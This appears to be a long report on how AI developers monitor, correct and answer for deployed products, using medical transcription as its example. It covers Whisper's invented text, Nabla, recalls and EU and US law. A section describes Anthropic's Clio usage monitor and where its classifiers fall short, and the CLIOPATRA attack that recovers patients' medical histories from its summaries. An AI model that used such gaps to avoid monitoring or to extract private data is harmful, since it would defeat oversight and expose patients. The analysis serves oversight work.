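A national health service is an intermediate case. It may be the only large buyer of some medical software in the country, and the ministry responsible for it can propose new laws. A developer that refuses its terms could lose nearly the whole national market, even if nobody intends to punish the developer.

"Lawful" is also a poor standard for medical software. A doctor may be legally free to dictate drug doses into a model that nobody has tested on drug names, because the law leaves much of this to professional judgement. But a doctor can't judge an error rate that the developer hasn't measured. The developer should therefore keep limits based on missing evidence even if it accepts "lawful use" for everything else. It can also state what would lift each limit, such as an error rate below an agreed level in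 a test on the chain's own recordings. The chain can then get the use it wants without a dispute over who decides.

The developer would do well to settle three other matters before the hospitals depend on its product:

- **Exceptions.** The contract should name the hospital staff who can use an emergency override on the spot, so that no doctor has to telephone the vendor first.
- **Questions about use.** The developer should have a named contact at the chain. If its staff instead ask the integrator about a rumour from one ward, the chain may hear a distorted version and conclude that the developer is interfering.
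- **Exit.** The Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. A hospital chain may need longer to test a replacement, so the developer should promise in advance to keep the product running for that period even if the two sides part on bad terms.

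## Monitoring how the product is used

After the sale, the developer needs to know whether anyone is using the product where they shouldn't, and whether it works where people do use it. Different parties hold the evidence. The requests to a hosted model can show that a hospital account opened for appointment letters now sends drug orders. The developer doesn't know what happened to the patients, so it can't tell whether the orders harmed anyone, but the hospital can check.

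### Signs of use in the wrong place

The easiest evidence to get is in account records, most of which the developer already keeps for billing. Suppose a customer used to send ten-minute dictation recordings during office hours and now sends thirty-second ones all night. Someone may have moved the product to a ward or an ambulance service. The customer may also have opened an office in another time zone, so the developer should ask before suspending anything. The developer can learn much less from a reseller's account, unless the reseller labels each hospital's requests.

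Safety classifiers can count requests as well as block them. The developer could spend a month silently counting recordings that mention a drug and a dose, and then decide whether this use is common enough to need a rule. But a classifier finds only the kinds of use it was trained to find.

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to look for uses that nobody had anticipated. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

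1. A model describes each conversation in a few words, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each group.
4. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio matched 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

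Grouping conversations can expose misconduct that isn't visible in any single one. Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable by itself, but Anthropic closed the accounts because they were working together. It also caught accounts that were reselling Claude without permission. Detecting resale helps a developer learn where its product goes.

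For ordinary research, Anthropic promises that Clio never analyses a specific customer's behaviour. This protects customers, but it also prevents this version from identifying the hospital that is breaking the rules. Anthropic's safety team uses a version without the last step, and a few authorised employees can trace its results to accounts and read conversations that Anthropic has flagged. Anthropic doesn't remove anyone's account based on Clio's output alone.

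The safety team also used Clio to check its classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, while catching only 31% of one group of role-play conversations with sensitive themes. These results date from 2024, and the classifiers have probably changed since. But Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it would probably still miss a single clinic using a dictation product for drug orders.

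Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which three outside research groups used it to study roughly 250,000 conversations. One group, at Stanford, found that people delegated consequential work in more than half of the conversations it studied. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, so they couldn't easily tell when the model had put a conversation in the wrong category. Some questions that had worked on a public collection of chats gave misleading categories on real ones. A developer that asked "Is this a medical consultation?" could similarly misclassify a novelist's hospital scene or a nurse's abbreviations.

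Summaries can also leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the chats they targeted, though fewer when the system analysed many more conversations. An outside audit for Anthropic's pilot had failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that it did not consider attackers who add their own conversations. The attacker must see the summaries, so a developer that monitors medical use has a good reason not to publish them.

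### What zero-retention agreements remove

Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer doesn't store the customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. Anthropic leaves trusted organisations with such agreements out of Clio, even for safety investigations. The developer can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives and see from the bill how much the customer uses.

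But if the developer learns in June that its model confuses two drug names, it can't search May's notes for the mistake. Hospitals have strong reasons to ask for these agreements, so the developer may know the least about the customers whose patients could suffer most. It can keep some evidence by counting before it deletes, such as how many dictations from each hospital mentioned a dose. But it has to decide in advance what to count, and with a delivered copy it gets the counts only if the customer sends them.

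### How Microsoft came to disable services to an Israeli military unit

Microsoft learned of one of its best-known cases of possible misuse from journalists. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process intercepted phone calls. The unit was collecting vast numbers of calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank every day, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). PC Gamer adds that the Guardian also reported claims that the military had used the material to blackmail and jail people and to help choose bombing targets, and that Microsoft engineers had worked closely with the unit. Microsoft had earlier said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service.

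On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and confirmed that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft's privacy commitments do not allow it in such an investigation.

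These records supported parts of the story. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A storage bill can show how much data a customer keeps in one place, but not that the data are phone calls. Smith credited the Guardian's outside sources with information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

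Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions that day, seven weeks after the Guardian's article and before the review had finished. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups then published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend all business contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

It is encouraging that the seller could test an accusation and act on it without reading the customer's data. But the seller needed the accusation first, and newspapers investigate armies far more often than dictation software in a small clinic. The person most likely to report a problem at the clinic is a nurse who may never have heard of the developer. A "report a problem" button in the product could send the nurse's message to the integrator and the developer at the same time.

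### Checking whether the product works on the ward

A product can work badly even where the developer intended it to be used. Hospitals can check for this before launch with a silent trial, such as running Epic's sepsis model with its alarms switched off. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, found that many sources recommend such trials because they let a hospital compare the product with its current practice without affecting care.

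Good results at launch may not last. The inputs can change, for instance when a hospital opens a cancer ward and starts admitting sicker patients. The same inputs can also start to mean something different. If doctors start giving a drug that lowers fever, a normal temperature becomes weaker evidence that a patient doesn't have sepsis. Engineers call both kinds of change drift.

Software can check for changed inputs by comparing the noise, length and number of speakers in this month's recordings with those in the test recordings. This is quick, but it doesn't show whether the notes have become worse. To find that out, someone has to compare a sample of notes with what people said.

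Suppose 2% of signed notes normally contain a serious error, and a clinician checks 200 randomly chosen notes each month. On average, four will contain a serious error. If the hospital investigates whenever there are ten or more, fewer than 1% of normal months will cause a false alarm. But if the error rate doubles to 4%, the count will reach ten in only about 28% of months. Investigating at eight raises that to about 55%, but causes a false alarm about once every 20 months. At 15 minutes a note, checking takes 50 hours a month, which is a lot for a small hospital.

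The clinician can also compare each draft with the signed version. If the drafts contained 20 serious errors and doctors corrected 15 before signing, they caught 75%. Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, made a related point in November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that AI has interpreted, but it won't know from that how often a brief glance catches a mistake.

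A product can perform well on average and still fail at a particular task. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a voice-based monitoring system with a completion rate of 94% for questions about daily activities but less than 10% for questions about treatments. Staff can also learn to ignore a product's alerts, even when they are accurate. *From Algorithm to Bedside* therefore recommends tracking how many alerts staff receive, how often they override them and how long they take to act, along with patient outcomes.

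### How many hospitals check

The latest national figures for the United States come from a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, such as sepsis alarms, in their patient record systems. Of those hospitals, 58% monitored or evaluated all or most of their models after launch, about 20% did so for some or a few, and 18% didn't know.

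Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey and put the share that monitored most or all of their models at 53%. The figures probably differ because they also counted hospitals whose models ran outside the record system. They found that 33% of hospitals with predictive models did not test most of them for accuracy on local patients or for bias, or monitor most of them after launch. Of those hospitals, 28% were already using generative AI in their record systems.

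These figures may overstate how well hospitals monitor their models. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and the survey covered whether they monitored their models, not how well. A hospital that checks 200 notes a month and one that holds an annual meeting could both have reported monitoring. Practice may have improved since 2024.

Small and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models for accuracy and bias, so an integrator that sells to them shouldn't assume they will design their own monitoring. The integrator could build the monthly sample into the product, so the software picks the notes and the clinician only has to mark the errors.

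### What adverse event reports miss

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain harm from medical devices to the FDA. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would likely cause either if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. The requirement doesn't cover software that isn't legally a device, such as a plain transcription product, even if its errors hurt someone.

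Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found only 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, most of which concerned a machine that identifies bacteria and a blood glucose meter. The makers of these two products may be more diligent about reporting, so the products aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

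The reports also leave out much of the deployment context. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two reports recorded a death, but according to both, the device was not the cause. The form's main category, malfunction, suits a broken meter better than a model that has become slightly less accurate for elderly patients. A doctor who sees one missed diagnosis cannot tell whether it is part of a pattern.

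Other countries' databases have similar problems. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 of them and found that most don't mark which devices contain AI. Approvals, incidents and recalls are usually in separate databases, which sometimes list the same product under different names. Incident reports can still alert a developer to an unfamiliar kind of failure, but they are a poor way to estimate how often failures happen.

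### How many uses without harm are enough?

Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from MAUDE because it doesn't record how often people used each device. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* makes this point about a non-AI treatment. To interpret an absence of injury reports, a developer needs to know how many times its product was used.

If each use causes harm with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so a staged delivery with no injuries in *n* uses shows only that the rate of harm is below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

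To rule out a rate of harm above 1 in 10,000, the seller needs to monitor 30,000 uses and find no harm in any of them. If it learns the outcome of only a tenth of uses, customers have to use the product 300,000 times for the seller to learn 30,000 outcomes.

A use counts as monitored only if the developer would have learned of any harm it caused. A developer that hosts the product and receives every recording, but never hears what happened to the patients, has therefore monitored no uses. The 30,000 monitored uses needed to support the claim rise to 60,000 if staff notice or report only half of all injuries, or to about 47,000 if reporting is complete but one injury occurs.

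The tenth of uses that the developer monitors must also resemble the rest, but hospitals that volunteer their data may have better staff and quieter rooms than the others. To get the same assurance for patients with a particular accent, who make up 2% of uses, the developer would need 30,000 monitored uses by those patients. That would take 1.5 million monitored uses, and so 15 million uses in total. For small groups, it is usually more practical to test the product directly, in this case with recordings of people who have the accent.

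### What regulators require

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked companies, hospitals and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. It noted that most evaluations rely on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as patients and clinical practice change. Its questions covered which measures people use, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look and how they protect privacy. The FDA said it was not proposing any policy. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

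In August 2026 the FDA included several possible approaches to monitoring, scaled to risk, in its discussion paper on generative AI. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the agency also hopes to finish its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime, a draft since January 2025, in the 2027 fiscal year. The most concrete step may be a contract for ECRI to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Schabacker announced it in November 2026 and was still looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its own network for reporting device problems.

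Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to plan how it will monitor the system and to collect data on performance throughout the system's life. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, so the monitoring should cover, for example, a ward alarm that depends on another vendor's risk rating. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents immediately.

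The provider must report the incident to the authorities once it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Under Article 73, the report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

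For medical devices, the EU's device regulation already requires incident reports, so the AI Act adds only a requirement to report breaches of fundamental rights. The device regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. This rule is useful for AI because a sudden doubling of minor errors, such as misspelt drug names that nurses correct, is a warning even if each error is trivial.

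In the speech example, the integrator is the provider and the manufacturer, so the hospital's reports go to the integrator. Neither law obliges the hospital to tell the speech developer, even if the fault lies in the developer's model. The developer therefore needs a right to that information in its contract.

### Detection and privacy

A developer that reads all of its customers' data might detect more misuse but lose the customers who are most careful with other people's information. Patients tell doctors things they wouldn't tell a software company, and some may say less if they think a stranger could listen to a recording of the visit. Customers also have secrets of their own, such as an unannounced product or a military plan.

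The developer can get much of the useful evidence without reading the customer's content. Account records can show that a customer's use has changed, and the hospital's own clinicians can compare notes with recordings they already have a right to hear. The hospital then sends the developer only the number of notes checked and errors found. Even totals could identify a patient in a small town if they included a detail such as "one error in a note about a rare disease".

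Totals don't help engineers repair an unfamiliar fault. If the model invents sentences during silences, for example, the engineers need to hear some of those silences. The hospital could ask a few patients for permission to share their recordings, or staff could act out similar conversations. Both options take longer than searching stored requests, and some faults may not appear in acted conversations.

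Zero retention is reasonable for a hospital that checks its own notes and shares the totals. It is much harder to justify for a reseller that won't name its customers, because the developer would have neither the requests nor anyone else's account of how people use the product. As a compromise, the developer could offer to keep such a reseller's requests for 30 days and open them only after a specific complaint or alarm. It should also record who opened them and why, so that an auditor can check that employees aren't browsing patients' consultations.

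## Acting on a known defect in products already in use

When monitoring reveals a fault, the developer can warn customers, narrow the permitted uses, correct the product, replace it or withdraw it. For example, the fault might be that the speech-to-text developer's model sometimes confuses two drug names that sound alike.

| Remedy | What the developer could do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
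| Warn | Tell hospitals to check both names in every note | Doctors stop checking after a few weeks |
| Narrow the uses | Block drug orders but keep drafting notes | Staff copy the wrong name from a note into an order |
| Correct | Retrain the model on recordings of both names | The new version confuses two other names |
| Replace | Move hospitals to an older version without the fault | The older version has faults of its own |
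| Withdraw | Stop the service | Doctors type their notes late at night, from memory |

The developer can use several of these measures in turn. For example, it could warn hospitals on the day it confirms the fault, block drug orders that evening and supply a corrected model a month later.

A warning helps only if the people who receive it can spot the error. A doctor who has just prescribed a drug can recognise a wrong name in the note, but a pharmacist who reads the note the next day probably can't.

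Severe, irreversible injuries strengthen the case for withdrawal, but losing the product can also hurt patients. If the fault injures four patients a month and going back to typed orders would injure six, withdrawing the product everywhere would cause two more injuries a month. But if all four injuries happen on children's wards, where typed orders would injure only one patient a month, blocking the product on those wards alone would cut the total from four to one.

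Hospitals can do without some products more easily than others. AI scribes, which draft notes of consultations, reduced documentation time by about 16 minutes a day in a study of five US hospitals, according to Mass General Brigham. A clinic could give that up for a month while the developer corrects a serious fault, but a ward that relies on a stroke alarm may not be able to go without it for that long.

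### How quickly a correction reaches users

The developer can correct a hosted model for everyone at once. If the developer has delivered copies, it has to find each holder, who then has to test and install the correction. An integrator that has retrained its copy would lose its own improvements by swapping in the new version. It has to repeat the retraining on that version, and its customers keep the fault until it finishes.

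A correction to a hosted product can also go wrong for every customer at once. Unless the original defect is urgent, the developer can first send a tenth of the recordings to the new version and compare the results with those from the old one.

### Whisper's invented sentences

OpenAI released the speech-to-text model Whisper in September 2022. Customers can use it as a hosted service or download its weights. OpenAI's *Whisper* page offers the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the model for. OpenAI's *Model Card*, which describes the model and its limits, recommends against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and strongly recommends testing it in the intended setting before deploying it.

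*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the hosted Whisper service produced text that nobody had spoken. The researchers used 13,140 recordings of about one sentence each, taken from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023, then checked by hand the transcripts that differed between the runs and contained extra words.

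The researchers found invented phrases or sentences in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Of the faulty transcripts, 38% contained something they considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. The method missed invented text that was identical in both runs, so the true rate was probably higher.

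Whisper added invented text to its transcripts of 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. People with aphasia pause more, and Whisper seems to fill some pauses with text. Koenecke and colleagues ran 187 recordings on which Whisper had failed in this way through five competitors' services and found nothing comparable. The comparison favours the competitors, because the recordings were chosen for Whisper's failures.

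A low rate of invented text per segment can still affect many conversations. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* calculates that at 1% per segment, a conversation of 100 segments has a 37% chance of containing no invented text (0.99¹⁰⁰). This assumes the errors are independent. A reader objected that they probably cluster in noisy recordings, in which case more conversations would have none and a few would have many.

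In December 2023 the researchers retested the 187 recordings, and only 12 still produced invented text. Chance can't explain most of the drop because, judging from the original results, 125 of the recordings had failed in both earlier runs. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the drop to an update in late November. Customers using the hosted service could benefit from the update without doing anything. A related improvement, a setting for skipping silences, helped only if someone knew about it and turned it on.

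Correcting a model doesn't correct the downloaded copies still in use, or any other models that learned the fault from its output. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that other developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts.

Outside researchers have also developed partial corrections. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes one that adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. It reduced the share of speech-free recordings for which a large version of Whisper invented text from about 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. Rates of invented text would be far lower in a consultation, where people are talking most of the time. Everyone who holds a copy of the model would have to add the correction themselves.

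### Nabla's medical version

In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, an integrator with offices in France and the United States (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*). Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits, and its staff knew that Whisper could invent text. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the article and that paper are not fully independent, but Nabla confirmed the central facts about its product.

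Nabla (2024) replied two days later that it did not use Whisper unmodified. It had spent three years and $5 million on its own version, which it trained on 7,000 hours of medical conversations with corrected transcripts. Nabla also described two checks on each note. Software splits the note into single facts, and a language model compares them with the transcript and what is known about the patient. The clinician who saw the patient then reviews the note.

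The software check can catch a fact that appears in the note but not in the transcript. It is much less likely to catch a sentence that Whisper added to the transcript, because the note then matches the transcript. The clinician has to catch that error by remembering what was said.

Nabla erased the original audio by default, so nobody could check the transcript against it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the Associated Press, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla answered that storing audio of every consultation would create more privacy and ethical problems than it solved. Clinicians could keep the audio of a visit if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed.

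Nabla's privacy argument is reasonable, but the lack of audio weakens its statement that, in 9 million visits, users had never reported invented text as a significant problem. Users can report only what they notice, and without audio they had no way to find what they had missed. Nabla also gave no error rate for its retrained model in its reply, which would have been the most useful evidence.

### What newer studies find

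Recent studies mostly examine the finished note, so they don't separate transcription errors from summarising errors. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial, assigned 238 doctors to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe for two months. Doctors reported that the notes "occasionally" had clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The trial recorded one mild safety event, and burnout scores improved by about 7% compared with the control group. A trial this size can show that doctors like a product, but it could easily miss a rare, serious injury.

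Checking notes against a known conversation gives better evidence about errors. For *One note in three* (2026), researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and recorded 618 findings, some of which describe the same error. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes one test consultation in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead. The note recorded that the clinician had applied the thumb splint.

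Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences for *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The clinicians judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment. The test covered 18 experimental set-ups, so the rates may not match those of any product on sale.

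Absurd errors are the least dangerous kind because any reader would notice them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic whose AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care. The same scribe once wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described a history of cancer, and a tired cardiologist could easily sign a note with that error.

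In England, patients often notice AI scribes' errors first. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports cases collected by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. One scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and the patient was told they had nerve damage. Another recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. These cases show how such errors reach patients, but not how common they are.

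### When a published warning is not enough

OpenAI was responsible for measuring Whisper's defect and telling people about it, and for its decision to release a version it could not recall. Nabla chose to use the model in medicine, so it had to show that its own version was accurate enough. Hospitals should have asked for that evidence before buying. Doctors were responsible for reading the notes, but nobody can expect them to remember every sentence of twenty consultations.

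It is debatable whether Nabla ignored OpenAI's warning. Nabla could argue that a note reviewed by a doctor is not a "decision-making context", and that it had followed the advice to test the model. OpenAI would have left less room for argument if it had written that Whisper may add sentences during pauses, and that nobody should use a transcript in a patient's record unless someone can compare it with the audio.

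Warnings can also change as a model passes between companies. Microsoft's catalogue page for *openai-whisper-large* advises using the model "with caution in high-risk domains", which is weaker than OpenAI's advice against such use. NVIDIA, which offers an adapted copy, tells downloaders that they assume the risk of any harm from the model's output. That disclaimer may help NVIDIA in a dispute, but it doesn't explain what a hospital should check.

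By October 2024 OpenAI knew from the press that thousands of clinicians were relying on a version of its model. It told Healthcare IT News that its policies for the hosted service prohibited use in "certain high-stakes decision-making contexts", while the open model came only with recommendations. In *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, Andrea Fox also names Hint Health, which used the hosted service to transcribe consultations. OpenAI could have asked Hint Health how doctors checked the notes and suspended its account if the answer was poor, but it had no such power over Nabla's copy of the open model.

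OpenAI's open release can fairly be defended because it let Nabla retrain the model for medicine and let outside researchers study the fault and find ways to reduce it. OpenAI had also disclosed the risk, and a developer can't supervise everyone who downloads a free model.

A warning is no longer enough once the developer knows that people are using the product despite it and still has an affordable way to reduce the harm. OpenAI could contact the medical integrators named in the press, offer them corrected weights, and publish a set of silent recordings so anyone could test a copy in an afternoon. None of this requires control over the copies. A developer that has done these things can argue much more credibly that the integrator bears the remaining responsibility.

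### US duties to report and correct medical devices

American law requires medical device manufacturers to report many repairs as well as injuries. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must generally tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting. The report must describe the problem and list the customers who received the device. If the manufacturer decides a correction doesn't need a report, it must record its reasons.

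A recall can involve either returning a device or correcting it where it is, so a software update can be a recall. The FDA puts recalls into three classes. Class I covers faults with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, Class II covers temporary harm or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers faults unlikely to cause harm. Manufacturers start most recalls, but the FDA can order one if the device would probably cause serious harm or death.

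An update that improves a device already working as specified is not a recall. This distinction is awkward to apply to AI. Suppose an update raises the share of sepsis cases an alarm catches from 60% to 70%. The update is an improvement if the manufacturer had promised 60%, but a correction if it had promised 70%.

These duties generally fall on the manufacturer of the finished device. The integrator may have no faults to report unless its contract requires the speech developer, as a supplier, to disclose them. The duties don't apply if the product isn't legally a device. Britain's device regulator had not classified AI scribes as medical devices by August 2026, according to Stanciuc, although NHS England expects makers of scribes that summarise consultations to register them.

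### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues compared the FDA's list of 950 AI-enabled devices with its recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of the list. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate recall, so one underlying fault can appear several times.

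About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. But many AI devices were new, and one cleared in 2023 couldn't yet have had a recall in its third year, so the share of early recalls may fall as the devices age. The FDA had not closed 108 of the recalls by the end of the study, and 20 had been open for more than three years. An open recall doesn't necessarily mean that hospitals are still using the faulty version.

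Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Larger sales could also explain part of the difference, because more users find more faults. So could better complaints departments, because a company that looks for faults will recall more products.

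The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, but it did not identify an error. A separate study of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, also linked missing information about clinical studies to more recalls. Devices with reports of incorrect use had an estimated recall hazard 3.3 times as high, but the data were compatible with no difference. Neither study could count faults that companies corrected through ordinary updates without calling them recalls.

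### AI in surgical devices

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In the first three years or so that TruDi was in use, before this change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The reports describe at least 10 injuries between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and one alleges that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

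Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

The rise from about three reports a year to about 25 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase. Surgeons may have used TruDi far more often after 2021, and the figures don't include the number of operations. The FDA can also receive several reports of one event, and companies or hospitals may report more readily after a lawsuit. An investigator would need the system's logs from each operation to compare the position shown on the screen with the instrument's real position.

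Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. Only 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern a broken cable or a flat battery, or an AI error that the person reporting didn't recognise.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, is a much better documented case of a change that removed protection. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, reused software from earlier machines. The Therac-20 had separate hardware that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe, so a software fault did little more than blow fuses. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died.

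The manufacturer had told one hospital that an overdose was impossible. After two accidents in Texas in 1986, it wrote to hospitals advising them to disable a key that operators used to edit the settings. The FDA objected that the letter didn't explain the danger. Without that explanation, operators may well re-enable the key.

### The incentive not to look

Many duties begin when a company learns of a fault, which gives it a reason not to look for faults. An internal report can also become evidence in court. Suppose a fault would cost $3 million to correct now and $20 million if outsiders discovered it later. A company that cared only about its own costs would prefer not to look if it thought the chance of outside discovery was below 15%. It would be ignoring the patients injured in the meantime. Holding companies liable for failing to make updates they should have made can change these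 figures.

Regulation can make it harder for a company to remain unaware of a defect. American medical device manufacturers must keep a file of complaints and investigate possible failures. For most injuries, they have 30 days to report from when any employee learns of the event, including a salesperson who sees it happen. One of the TruDi lawsuits alleges that an Acclarent representative was watching the operation. The rules also state that a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, which removes one reason not to report.

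These rules depend on the regulator reading the reports. Some manufacturers have sent the FDA summaries that cover many events at once, under exemptions the agency didn't make public. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* that found 57% of these summaries identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly claimed to cover a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from the count. The FDA has also lost expertise. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main units left or lost their jobs in 2025.

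Outside researchers make it more likely that a defect will be found, but they need access to the product. Koenecke and colleagues could test Whisper because anyone could buy the hosted service and because they had recordings with reliable transcripts. AI medical scribes are harder to test. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* relied on clinicians checking their own notes, and explains that the products' proprietary design makes independent validation difficult. A hospital could insist on a contract that lets it test the product and publish the results.

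A developer can also commit to checking for defects before it suspects any. It could keep the audio from a random one in 1,000 visits, with the patient's consent, until a clinician has compared it with the note. At its 2024 volume of about 4.5 million visits a year, Nabla would keep up to 4,500 recordings. That is enough to find common errors, and the company would still delete the other 99.9% of the audio. The person who runs the check should not report to the head of sales, and any fault they find should count in their favour at their next pay review.

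## Working out who pays when the product causes harm

Even a developer that looks hard for defects will miss some, and an injured patient needs someone to pay for care and lost income. Who pays depends on which of two kinds of legal rule applies. A company is liable under negligence if it failed to take reasonable care, and under strict liability if its product was defective, even if the company was careful.

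### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Rules from 1985 still cover older products. The directive defines software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, mention AI systems and apply the rule whether the customer runs a copy of the software or uses it through the cloud (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, 2024).

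Information is not a product, though. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim by a newspaper reader who had followed a health tip that mistakenly said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that its model's wrong answer is also information. The argument looks weak, because the new directive's recitals treat software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and a model that writes "fifty" when the doctor said "fifteen" has made an error in execution. But no court has settled the point for AI under the directive.

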